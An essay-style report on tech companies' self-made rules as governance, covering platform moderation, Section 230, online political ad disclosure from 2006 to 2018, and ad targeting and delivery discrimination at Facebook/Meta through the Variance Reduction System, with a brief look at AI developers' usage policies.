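# Company Rules as AI Governance: The Record of Platform Policies and What It Suggests for AI Developers' Usage Policies

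## How companies come to make the rules, and how to judge them

Technology companies write many of the rules for what people may do online. Meta, Google and TikTok each write and enforce platform policies, which are rules for the users and advertisers on their services. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have usage policies, which set out what customers may use a model for. Neither kind of policy is law, but legislatures in the United States have regulated so little of this area that a company's own rule has often been the only one in force.

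Two fast-moving technologies account for most of the history. The first was automated ad targeting, software that let advertisers choose who could see an ad by location, age, interests or other attributes, and buy the space without speaking to a salesperson. The second was generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request, which reached a mass public after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A campaign can now make a political ad with generative AI and choose its audience with automated targeting. A political ad is a paid message about a candidate, party, election or contested public issue, although each company and each law defines the term differently.

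### Platforms as governors

The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, used interviews, archives and internal documents to study how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube policed their users' posts. She argues that speech regulation used to involve two parties, a state and the speakers and publishers it might silence, and that platforms now stand between them. She found that the companies did not fit courts' and scholars' comparisons to company towns, broadcasters or newspaper editors. She preferred the term "governance" because the companies had a central body that made rules and staff who applied them, and they tended to amend the rules when governments, journalists, campaign groups or users pressed them to.

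Her main worry was accountability. Users had no direct say over the rule-makers, and the same rules did not apply to everyone. Facebook disclosed in December 2015 that it judged posts by Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, under separate rules.

Klonick studied posts rather than ads, and the companies have changed many details since 2018. But a rule on ads goes through the same five steps as a rule on posts: writing, detection, sanction, appeal and disclosure.

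Platforms' written rules tend to grow. In November 2009 Facebook's reviewers worldwide worked from a single page of things to delete. Dave Willner, who had just joined the team, drafted a replacement of roughly 15,000 words, and by 2018 the internal rulebook ran to more than eighty pages. Willner wanted different reviewers to reach the same answer. He told Klonick that forty college students instructed to delete racist speech would not agree on what was racist. So Facebook replaced broad standards (the equivalent of "don't drive too fast") with rules that resemble a numerical speed limit. For threats of violence, reviewers checked whether a post gave a time, a place, a method and a target, and removed it if it gave any three. Such rules are easy to apply but give wrong results in edge cases.

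Detection is easiest when a platform already knows what it is looking for. PhotoDNA, a picture-matching program, turns known images of child sexual abuse into numerical signatures and compares each upload with them before publication. Klonick put the known set at about 720,000 images. Political ads have no such signature. Whether an energy company's ad about clean power is political depends on the definition and on what a legislature is debating at the time. Platforms relied on user reports and human reviewers for material that software could not classify.

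Sanctions ranged from a warning label to a permanent ban. On Facebook, two removed posts within a certain period might bring a 24-hour suspension. YouTube's reviewers could remove a video without penalizing the account, or they could also add a "strike" against it. Timing matters more for ads than this range of sanctions suggests, because an ad removed after a week has already reached its audience.

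Appeal rights varied widely between platforms. When Klonick wrote, Twitter users could appeal any action taken under its rules, while Facebook users could appeal only the loss of a profile or page, not decisions about a single post.

Disclosure, the last step, covers what a company publishes about its rules and their enforcement. Klonick had to rely partly on a reviewers' manual that a worker at one of Facebook's contractors had leaked. In July 2016, a live video of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile disappeared from Facebook for a few hours. Facebook blamed a "technical glitch" and gave no further details.

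### Why the companies fill the gap

Klonick found that platforms moderated because of American free-speech norms, a sense of corporate responsibility, and the commercial need to keep users from leaving. These motives explain why companies want rules. Public authorities did not write the rules first for separate reasons, which involve Congress, the Constitution and a 1996 statute.

Congress moves slowly. In *Section 230* (2024), the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, counted dozens of proposals since 2019 to amend the main law on platform liability. Congress had enacted none of them; the law's last amendment, a sex-trafficking measure, was signed in 2018. Children's safety bills have fared little better, despite support in both parties. In June 2026 the House passed a package by 267 votes to 117, but without the "duty of care" that senators called essential,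 according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Senate had a competing bill. YouTube, by contrast, expanded its one-page list of banned content into a six-page booklet in a few months in 2006.

The First Amendment limits the rules a legislature can make about speech. According to a Jotwell review of Klonick's article, government can punish fraud, true threats and copyright infringement, but not most harassment, hate speech or falsehood. Companies can restrict such speech, and Facebook can refuse an ad that Congress could not ban, because the amendment restrains the state and courts have declined to treat firms such as AOL and Google as arms of the state.

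Courts can block even disclosure laws. Maryland required online platforms with at least 100,000 unique visitors a month to keep a public database of requests to buy political ads, according to the Brennan Center, which filed a brief defending the law. The Washington Post and other media organisations sued, and a federal appeals court sided with them in 2019. Justia's *The Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) summarises the ruling. The judges accepted that the state had important aims but objected that it had singled out political speech and compelled newspapers to publish particular information. The injunction protected only the organisations that had sued, so the case did not settle what a state may demand of a social network.

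The Supreme Court has left the larger question open too. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate content, and sent both cases back to lower courts. The law professor Eric Goldman (2024) stresses that the majority still described content moderation as protected speech. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien 2024), written for the privacy group EPIC, reads the opinion more narrowly. It argues that the Court signalled protection for a platform that enforces its own content guidelines, but that other choices about what users see may not qualify. If McBrien is right, a law on how software selects an ad's audience would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a law on which ads a platform must accept.

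Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. In 1991 a court found that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory post, partly because it did not review its forums. In 1995 another court held a rival, Prodigy, liable as a publisher because it did delete some posts. A service that moderated posts therefore risked more liability than one that did not. Congress responded in 1996 with two protections. No court may treat a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and a service that removes objectionable material in good faith is not liable for removing it. In 1997 an appeals court extended the protection to services that left a post up after someone complained about it.

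Platforms therefore took on little legal risk by writing rules or by enforcing them badly. Judges have used Section 230 to dismiss claims of defamation, negligence and housing discrimination. The statute has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, but it does not distinguish paid speech from unpaid. A draft amendment from Senator Warner's office would withdraw protection where a service "accepted payment to make the speech available", which would include every ad.

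Section 230's protection has weakened recently, mainly in lawsuits over a product's design instead of its users' posts. In August 2026 a federal appeals court let some 2,400 lawsuits over addictive design go ahead against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. The judges held that the companies had appealed too early and, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, did not decide whether Section 230 covers design. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that small services will now have to pay for long lawsuits that they should eventually win. Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17.1 billion to settle claims by 29 states that it had hidden its products' harms to young people, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

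AI developers cannot count on the same protection. Section 230 covers information provided by "another", and a model composes its own output. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises that Section 230 may not cover tools that generate or transform content. A developer that writes a usage policy may therefore face more legal risk in court than Facebook did in 2009.

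### Who writes the rule, and who can enforce it

Self-regulation means that companies write, enforce and change the rules that bind them, without a legal duty to do so. Facebook's Community Standards, the public version of the rulebook Willner began, are a clear example, because Facebook chose to publish them and can rewrite them at any time.

Under co-regulation, a public authority requires, approves or checks a company's rules. Meta's settlement with 29 states is an example. Meta agreed to pay and to make sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). A federal judge approved the deal, and Meta still runs both products.

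Public regulation means the state writes the rule and can punish a breach. For example, federal law makes it a crime to distribute or possess images of child sexual abuse, and platforms must remove them regardless of their own policies. A subject can move from one arrangement to another over time, so a label such as "public regulation" describes a rule at a given date, not a company.

### Six yardsticks

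Company rules differ so much that a fair comparison needs fixed measures. One is speed of response, the time between a problem becoming public and a rule taking effect, and companies ought to do best on this measure. Another is coverage, the share of the relevant activity that the rule reaches. A ban on political ads does not cover unpaid posts, and an AI developer's usage policy has little effect on how people use an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it without the developer.

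Stability concerns how long a rule lasts and what it takes to change it. Facebook changed its rules on seven topics, including credible threats and Kurdish flags, between versions 6.1 and 6.2 of its leaked manual. Some revisions fix a fault and others abandon a commitment, so it matters why rules change as well as how often. Stability also conflicts with speed, because a company that can write a rule in a week can drop it just as quickly.

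Consistency across countries means that people in different places get the same rule and the same enforcement effort. Under Facebook's manual, reviewers had to refer all attacks on Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, to a supervisor. Differences between countries are easier to defend when they follow from local law than when they follow from where a company has chosen to hire reviewers. Finally, independent checking means that someone outside the company can test its claims against data the company did not select.

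Error rates need more care, because the same results can produce a flattering figure or a damning one. Suppose a platform requires a label on every political ad. It runs 100 ads in a day, 10 of them political. Its reviewers catch four of the political ads and mistakenly flag two nonpolitical ones.

| | Caught | Not caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ads | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Other ads | 2 | 88 | 90 |
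| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The six political ads that reviewers missed are false negatives, because the rule covers them. The pizzeria's ad and the other nonpolitical ad that reviewers flagged are false positives, because the rule does not cover them. With eight errors in 100 ads, the platform could truthfully announce that it gets 92% of decisions right. Yet it missed six of the 10 political ads, a miss rate of 60%. Reviewers wrongly flagged only two of the 90 nonpolitical ads, or about 2%, but those two made up a third of all the ads they flagged.

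The overall figure looks good because most ads are not political, and a platform can easily get those right by leaving them alone. A platform that checked nothing would make 10 errors and score 90%, two points lower than the platform that checked. The effect is stronger when political ads are rarer. If only one ad in 100 were political, a platform that missed it would still be right 99% of the time.

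The miss rate is also the hardest number to obtain. The platform's records don't distinguish the six missed ads from the other uncaught ads, so somebody has to review all 94 to find them. Outsiders can do that only if the company publishes every ad it runs, including those it never classed as political.

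## 2006 to 2018: online political ads before and after the first identity checks

### A public rule with a gap

A 2002 statute regulated "public communications" about federal candidates, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, at first defined the term to exclude everything online. A federal court rejected that definition in *Shays v. FEC*, and the commission revised it in 2006. According to the FEC's *Internet final rules* (2006), the new definition added only ads that someone paid to place on another person's website, leaving out blogs, emails and a person's own site. In the Federal Register (2006), the commissioners reasoned that paid advertising differed from other uses of the internet because it was expensive, while most people could afford the other uses.

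The rule for disclaimers, the lines that tell readers who paid for an ad, was narrow too. A political committee, such as a candidate's campaign, needed one on its paid ads, website and mass emails. Anyone else needed one only on a paid ad with certain content, such as an explicit call to elect or defeat a federal candidate. A group could generally run an ad attacking a senator's record on guns without naming itself, as long as the ad didn't tell people how to vote.

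Even campaigns soon had a way around the disclaimer. Google sold text ads with a 25-character headline and 70 characters of text, and one phrase of the required wording took up 57 characters for some groups. In 2010 Google asked the FEC whether political committees could put the disclaimer on the page that opened when a user clicked the ad. According to the FEC's *AO 2010-19* (2010), the commission said this would not break the law but could not find four votes for any shared reasoning. Roll Call's *FEC Permits Short Google Ads Without Disclaimers* (2010) reported that Facebook's lawyers had also sent a letter, arguing that Facebook's ads fell under an old exemption for bumper stickers, pins and pens.

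Facebook made its own request in 2011. According to ClickZ's *Facebook Gets No Decision from FEC on Ad Disclaimers*, its representative told the commissioners that "zero percent" of the ads on Facebook carried such disclaimers and suggested that they approve existing practice. The FEC split 3–3 on each of two draft opinions and issued neither, so advertisers carried on without disclaimers. Television stations had to disclose information about their political ads to the public, but no federal rule required Facebook to.

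### The Russian ads

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online, bought ads on Facebook and Instagram from 2015 to 2017. Facebook first identified 3,393 of them and later raised the count to 3,519, according to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Exposing Russia’s Effort to Sow Discord Online*. More than 11.4 million Americans saw at least one. The agency spent about $100,000 on the ads over two years.

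Special counsel Robert Mueller's February 2018 indictment alleged that the Russians had bought political ads in the names of American people and organisations. They had also stolen Americans' Social Security numbers and used them to open bank accounts, according to RFE/RL's *Facebook To Use Postcards To Verify Ad Buyers To Prevent Election Meddling*.

The ads were a small part of the operation. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* concluded that they "were not key" to it, and compared them with more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. No rule about ads could have covered those posts and tweets, which cost nothing to publish. Even with perfect enforcement, the FEC's disclaimer rule would have done little about the ads, because over 66% of them contained a term related to race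 and the overwhelming majority of the agency's content did not clearly support any candidate.

In October 2017 Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain introduced the Honest Ads Act. It would have extended the disclosure rules for broadcast political ads to online ones and made large platforms keep a public file of them. Congress did not pass it. Facebook, which had asked for an exemption from disclaimers in 2011, then voluntarily adopted much of what the bill proposed.

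### Facebook's check, step by step

Facebook announced in October 2017 that only advertisers it had authorised could run electoral ads. In April 2018, two of its vice-presidents, Goldman and Himel (2018), announced in *Making Ads and Pages More Transparent* that the company was extending the requirement to "issue ads" on political topics under national debate. They conceded that the company had been slow to notice foreign interference in 2016. The Russians had mostly bought issue ads, which the extended rule covered.

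Facebook's authorisation process for political advertisers took about two weeks, according to The Intercept's *Facebook Is Demanding Personal Information From Political Advertisers, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2018). The advertiser first gave Facebook a government identity document, the last four digits of a Social Security number and a home address. Facebook then mailed a unique code to that address, and the advertiser entered it to prove they were in the United States. Finally, the advertiser stated who was paying for the ads.

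The letter was probably the most useful step against this adversary, because somebody in St Petersburg with a stolen Social Security number would still need an accomplice at an American address to receive it.

On 24 May 2018, Leathern (2018) announced in *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content* that every election or issue ad shown in the United States on Facebook and Instagram must now carry a "Paid for by" line. Clicking on the line opened a public archive, the first version of what Facebook now calls the Ad Library. The archive showed each ad's budget, how many people had seen it, and their age, location and gender. Anyone in the world could search it, and Facebook promised to keep ads there for seven years. If a user reported an unlabelled political ad, Facebook would take it down, archive it, and bar the advertiser from running political ads until it completed the check.

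Facebook began enforcing the checks seven months after it first announced them, faster than an agency that had been stuck on the same question since 2010. The speed caused problems. Congressional staff objected to handing over their personal data, although Facebook said it deleted the information after authorisation. AFP (2018) reported that Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, acknowledged that politicians had complained and that manual reviews meant delays.

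Twitter opened an "ads transparency center" in June 2018 and put a badge and a disclaimer on ads for federal campaigns, a narrower category than Facebook's. Google's version had the advantage of using official identifiers, such as a campaign's FEC number, while Facebook accepted whatever name the advertiser typed. In *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (2020), the New York University computer scientists Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy recommended Google's method. They studied Facebook, however, because neither Google nor Twitter released enough data for a comparable analysis.

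### Who was really paying?

In late October 2018, shortly before the midterm elections, reporters at VICE News passed Facebook's identity check with valid identification and proof of residence. They then typed false names into the "Paid for by" line. Facebook approved ads in the names of Vice President Mike Pence, Democratic Party chairman Tom Perez and "Islamic State", but refused "Hillary Clinton" without explaining why. Some of the ads were exact copies of ads Russian agents had run in 2016. Facebook told the reporters that only the false sponsor names broke its rules, not the ads' content.

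A second test, by VICE News (2018), was more systematic. The reporters set up 10 fake pages with no content, under names such as "Ninja Turtles PAC", and applied to run ads on behalf of all 100 sitting US senators. Facebook approved every application, typically within a few minutes, and refused only Mark Zuckerberg's name in this round.

By its own account, VICE bought no ads in the second test, although Edelson and colleagues write that the senators' ads ran. The test therefore measured only approval and could not show how often real advertisers lied. Still, Facebook approved all 100, so it is hard to believe that anyone there was checking the names against more than a short list of blocked ones.

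Facebook had checked the identity of the person who placed the ad but taken that person's word for who was paying. So the company knew who was behind the "Mike Pence" ad, but the voters the label was meant to inform would have seen a false name. Facebook admitted to ProPublica that it could not "scalably" verify the names. ProPublica was then investigating a real case in which a group called America Progress Now was using Bernie Sanders's image to urge Democrats to vote for the Green Party. Its reporters could find no corporate record of the group. That same week, according to the digital rights group EDRi, Business Insider ran ads "paid for by Cambridge Analytica". Warner and Klobuchar (2018), whose names were among the 100, wrote to Zuckerberg to complain.

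### What the archive made it possible to count

After VICE showed that the system could fail, Edelson and colleagues set out to measure how often advertisers failed to comply. Each week they downloaded Facebook's list of pages that had run political ads, then used the archive's data feed to collect those pages' ads. They collected about 3.7 million ads from the first year of enforcement, on which advertisers had spent more than $620 million.

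Of the pages that ran political ads, 54.6% never named a payer, but most of these pages were tiny, and their spending averaged roughly $220. Together with pages that named a payer only some of the time, they ran 357,099 ads without a disclosure, about a tenth of the total. Those ads accounted for at least $37 million, or about 6% of spending.

All of these ads were in the archive because Facebook had caught them, though only after users had seen them. The researchers could not count the political ads that Facebook missed, because the data feed contained only ads already classed as political. Facebook certainly missed some, since ProPublica had found it easy in 2018 to spot political ads that were not in the archive. *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) later examined nonpolitical ads as well.

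Edelson and colleagues also asked three experts to grade a random sample of 330 "Paid for by" lines. About 77% followed Facebook's rules on format, and most of the rest broke them only by including extra words. Only 3% obscured the payer with an acronym or named nobody. The grades covered only the form of each line, so "Mitch McConnell" would have passed even if someone else had paid for the ad.

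The researchers looked for hidden sponsors by searching for near-identical ads on pages that declared no connection with each other. They found 16 groups of pages that posed as separate communities and had spent about $4 million between them. One group had 23 pages, including "Our Part Of Ohio" and "Union Patriots", and each page named itself as the payer. The group spent $163,539, an average of $23 an ad.

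Sanctions were weak as well. Leathern had promised to bar advertisers who skipped the check, but the researchers saw little or no consequence for repeat offenders, because Facebook acted on one ad at a time. BoredPanda, a Lithuanian entertainment company, was behind ads on 116 pages, none of which ever named a payer, even after Facebook had repeatedly taken their ads down. As a foreign company, BoredPanda probably could not have passed the identity check, but it got around it by not declaring its ads as political. The researchers advised "trust but verify", meaning that Facebook should check what advertisers told it and outsiders should be able to check Facebook.

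### The rule tightens, and the FEC catches up

Facebook began to check sponsors in the autumn of 2019. Harbath and Schiff (2019), in *Updates to Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics in the US*, acknowledged that some advertisers had tried to use misleading "Paid for by" lines. From mid-September an organisation could supply a tax number, an FEC number or a government web domain with a matching email address, and Facebook would mark it as a "Confirmed Organization". Groups without these had two weaker options. They could give a phone number, a business email, a postal address and a matching website, or run ads under the legal name of the page's administrator. Facebook first planned to pause the ads of anyone who had not complied by mid-October, then moved the deadline to 7 November.

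This would have stopped the senators test in its original form, because a reporter with only a driver's licence would have had to use their own name. Someone willing to build a website and rent a mailbox might still have got "Ninja Turtles PAC" approved. Registration also does not reveal who funds an organisation. Edelson and colleagues expected that checking names would push corporate front groups to give their registered names, which helps mainly because watchdogs track who is behind such groups. Meta still requires authorisation for political ads, and the platforms introduced broader checks on ordinary advertisers only later.

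The FEC adopted its own rule for small online ads in December 2022, more than four years after Facebook introduced its "Paid for by" line. *FEC Imposes New Disclaimer Requirements for Small Digital Ads*, a law firm's briefing, recounts the years of disagreement that preceded the rule. An advertiser with too little room for the full disclaimer may now use a short one that names the payer and gives the reader a way to see the full one. The FEC's rule has the force of law, so no company can drop it, but it did not extend disclaimers to issue ads in general or create a public archive.

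The archive deserves the most credit of anything in Facebook's response. Before 2018 an outsider had no practical way to see a political ad aimed at somebody else, let alone search for it a year later. Edelson and colleagues found most of the failings they documented through data that Facebook had chosen to publish. They thanked the company for it and, according to NYU Tandon's *Researchers report widespread disclosure violations in political advertising on Facebook*, said that no other ad platform was open enough for them to detect disinformation campaigns.

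But Facebook also decided what stayed in the archive. The researchers had copies of 7,817 ads that later became inaccessible. When they checked a sample of 300 removed ads, 79% did not seem to belong in the archive, though others came from candidates for office. Facebook restored another 46,210 ads after the researchers pointed out that they were missing. Facebook also promised to keep ads for only seven years. Leathern's announcement now carries a note that the first ads would start being removed on 24 May 2025. On that schedule, the ads from the 2018 midterms were gone by the end of 2025.

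## 2016 to 2026: limits on targeting ads by race, sex and other attributes

Journalists and civil rights groups pointed out that Facebook's targeting tools let advertisers keep ads from people of a particular race or sex. This can be illegal in ads for housing, jobs and credit. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. Such characteristics are known as protected attributes.

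A decades-old federal law already covered this subject, whereas Congress had not legislated on online political ads. But nobody had settled how that law applied to a company that sold the targeting tools and ran the software behind them. From 2016, Facebook changed its rules several times, and people outside the company kept testing the changes and finding gaps.

### "Ethnic affinity"

In 2016 reporters at ProPublica ran housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook guessed these affinities from users' activity, without asking their race, and let advertisers select them from a menu. Other options included religious affiliation, language and marital status, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Advertisers could also draw a red line around an area on a map to exclude everyone who lived there. American mortgage lenders once did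 much the same to Black neighbourhoods on paper maps, a practice called redlining.

Facebook responded by banning certain attributes from housing ads. It changed the category's name to "multicultural affinity" and reclassified it as a behaviour instead of a demographic. When ProPublica repeated its test in 2017, housing advertisers could still exclude people by race. ProPublica and other news outlets also found that advertisers could exclude religious groups, and could use the exclusion tools for job and insurance ads. In 2022, ProPublica wrote that such problems had persisted for years while Facebook pledged to fix them.

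Even with proper enforcement of the ban, advertisers could still have discriminated by using a proxy, information that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated. In a segregated city, for example, an advertiser can exclude most Black residents by excluding a few ZIP codes, without mentioning race.

### The 2019 settlement and Special Ad Audiences

The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook in March 2018 for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from seeing their ads. Facebook settled a year later. From December 2019, anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit in the United States had to identify those ads to Facebook, which then disabled many of the targeting options for them. According to Search Engine Journal, advertisers could no longer target these ads by age, gender, ZIP code, multicultural affinity, or any detailed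 option that appeared to relate to a protected attribute.

As of May 2026, Meta's rules for developers, *Special Ad Categories*, generally fix the age range for these ads at 18 to 65 and over and let advertisers choose interests only from an approved list. In the United States, an advertiser who picks an address must include everywhere within at least 15 miles of it. A circle of that size covers about 700 square miles, so it is hard to single out a neighbourhood.

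These limits apply only if the advertiser labels the ad correctly or Meta notices that the label is missing. Facebook relied mostly on automated review, supported by human reviewers, to catch unlabelled ads. After the settlement, a care agency in Wisconsin ran a job ad that excluded people over 54 and singled out those with an African American "multicultural affinity", presumably because neither the agency nor Facebook had classed it as a job ad.

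The settlement also changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds Facebook users who share "common qualities" with people on a list the advertiser uploads, such as its past customers. An estate agent whose clients had all been white could use it to reach more people like them. Facebook agreed that, for housing, job and credit ads, the tool would no longer consider age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, ZIP code, or the profile field "interested in". It called the modified version Special Ad Audiences.

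Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the new Special Ad tool was less biased than the older Lookalike tool. They used New York's voter records, which give each voter's sex and age, to build lists of 10,000 people with a chosen share of men. They made an audience from each list with each tool, then showed both audiences the same ad for Google's search engine.

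When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people who saw the Lookalike ad were women, compared with 91.2% for Special Ad Audiences. Lists of men produced audiences that were over 99% men with Lookalike and over 95% men with Special Ad Audiences. The pattern for age was similar, and a list of people aged 18 to 24 produced an audience with an average age of 21.9 with either tool. The researchers also acted as an employer looking for candidates who resembled its current staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees. The resulting audience skewed heavily towards men aged 25 to 34.

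Software can reproduce a gender bias without data on gender, because other data can serve as proxies for it. Suppose three habits, such as following certain pages, are each twice as common among women as among men, and are otherwise unrelated. In a population with equal numbers of women and men, a person with one of the habits has a two-in-three chance of being a woman. A person with all three is eight times as likely to be a woman as a man (2 × 2 × 2), a probability of 89%. Facebook's software could draw on far more than three signals, so it could reconstruct most of the information lost when the gender field was removed.

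Facebook had removed the fields it had promised to remove, and Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse it of breaking the settlement. But the settlement controlled the software's inputs and set no standard for the resulting audience. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, was then proposing a rule that took the same approach to housing discrimination generally.

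### Skewed delivery

The fixes described so far concerned targeting. Usually only some of the people an advertiser targets see the ad, and the platform decides which ones in a second stage called ad delivery. Each time a user's feed has space for an ad, Facebook holds an instant auction among the advertisers trying to reach that user. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook favours ads it predicts the user will find relevant.

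In March 2019, days after the civil rights settlement, HUD brought a charge against Facebook that covered ad delivery as well as targeting. Facebook replied that the agency had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) looked for such evidence in *Discrimination through optimization*, spending over $8,500 on hundreds of ads. Their basic method was to run two or more ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and change only the content. Since the ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook handled the content.

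The researchers ran an ad about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics, and targeted neither by sex. The bodybuilding ad still reached an audience that was over 75% men, and the cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% women. The picture affected who saw an ad far more than the text did. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, even though neither men nor women had changed how often they clicked.

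That suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself rather than relying on users' responses. To check, the researchers made the pictures 98% transparent, so that they looked blank white to people but still contained the image data. When shown to US users in general, the invisible versions of stereotypically masculine pictures reached audiences that were about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the feminine ones, a gap that viewers' reactions could not have caused.

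Race was harder to measure because Facebook does not report it, but Facebook does report the region where people saw an ad. The researchers took voter records from North Carolina, which list race, and built an audience of white voters from one group of regions and Black voters from another, so they could infer each viewer's race from their region. For the housing ads, they repeated the test with the regions swapped, in case the results reflected different tastes in housing between places such as Charlotte and Wilmington.

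They advertised eleven kinds of job with this method, using five pictures for each. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Some housing ads reached audiences that were over 72% Black, while others reached audiences that were about 51% Black. The advertiser's budget also affected delivery. Identical ads reached audiences that were over 55% male on the lowest budgets and under 45% male on the highest, probably because women cost more to reach and low bidders lose those auctions.

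The defence that a platform is only showing people what they want to see is weaker for job ads than for music ads. It seems fair enough for the researchers' ads about country music and hip-hop albums, which reached audiences that were 80% and 13% white, respectively. But a woman who would like to work in forestry may never learn of a vacancy because the software predicts that women won't click on the ad, and she cannot correct that prediction by clicking on an ad she never sees. Ali and colleagues tested only their own ads and could not say how skewed job ads are in general, but they showed that an employer could follow every targeting rule and still reach mostly one sex. They suggested that this might also make it harder for platforms to present themselves as neutral publishers under Section 230.

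### Meta removes sensitive interests

Facebook's parent company, newly renamed Meta, turned back to targeting in November 2021. Roth (2021), in *Facebook and Instagram will delete 'sensitive' ad targeting groups linked to race*, reported that it would stop offering detailed targeting options on sensitive subjects. The removal took effect in 2022 and covered interests tied to health, religion, politics and similar matters. Unlike the 2019 limits, it applied to ads of every kind, and no settlement required it. (Google had already restricted targeting for election ads, and the EU later limited political targeting by law.)

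Removing a menu option makes crude exclusion harder, but as with the 2019 changes, advertisers may still be able to use proxies. An advertiser who can no longer target people interested in an illness may be able to target people interested in the diet that goes with it. Advertisers outside housing, jobs and credit could still target people by age, gender and location. The removal also did not change ad delivery, which Ali and colleagues had identified as a source of skew more than two years earlier.

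### The Variance Reduction System

It took a federal lawsuit to change how Meta delivered housing ads. The Justice Department took over HUD's case, sued Meta in June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. According to Arab News' *US, Meta settle lawsuit over discrimination in housing advertising tool*, the department said the 2019 deal had not addressed delivery by machine learning. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build the Variance Reduction System, which was meant to make the people who saw a housing ad resemble those eligible to see it. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time.

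The parties signed the agreement before deciding how well the system had to work. They gave themselves until December 2022 to agree on numerical standards. If they had failed, the agreement would have lapsed and both sides would have been free to litigate the original case.

The system starts from two sets of percentages. A group's eligible share is its share of the audience that the advertiser's targeting allows. Its delivered share is its share of the ad's impressions, meaning the number of times the ad appeared on somebody's screen. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between them:

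variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of impressions and women 60%. Each gap is 0.1, and the variance is half their sum, which is 0.1, or 10%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The formula halves the sum because each impression moved reduces both gaps.

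The calculation for race classifies people as Black, Hispanic, white or other. Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes with a standard statistical method, so the measurement relies on the same correlation between race and ZIP code that had let advertisers discriminate. The eligible shares also give more weight to people who see more ads. If women make up half of the eligible people but see 60% of all the ads shown to that group, the baseline is 60% women.

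A variance of 10% can still mean that a minority group sees an ad far less often than its share of the eligible audience would predict. If Black users make up 20% of the eligible audience and receive 10% of the impressions, with white users receiving the difference, the variance is exactly 10%. A group that makes up a tenth of the eligible audience could receive no impressions, and the ad would still be within the limit.

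To reduce the variance, Meta changes what it bids on the advertiser's behalf. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the auction formula, in which an ad's total value is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will act on the ad, plus a score for the ad's quality. For example, an ad with a bid of $10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.05 has a total value of 0.25 and loses to a rival with 0.28. If the system raises the bid by a fifth, to $12, the total value becomes 0.29 and the ad wins.

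While an ad runs, the system periodically measures its variance. It then raises bids for users who seem likely to bring the delivered shares closer to the eligible ones, and lowers them for others. The software that adjusts the bids does not receive the individual user's race or sex. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest overall measurement. Advertisers do not learn what adjustments Meta has made or what they cost.

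The parties agreed on coverage targets, the percentages of housing ads that had to fall within a variance of 10% or 5%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) reported the targets to the court, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) gives Meta's results for the first stage. The figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the vast majority, were as follows.

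| Share of housing ads within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Meta's result, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

### What the outside reviewer could check

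Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, was hired to verify these figures every four months. In its first review, it recalculated Meta's coverage and found a difference of 0.0% on every measure. Guidehouse used totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, so the match showed that Meta's calculations were correct but not that the totals were right.

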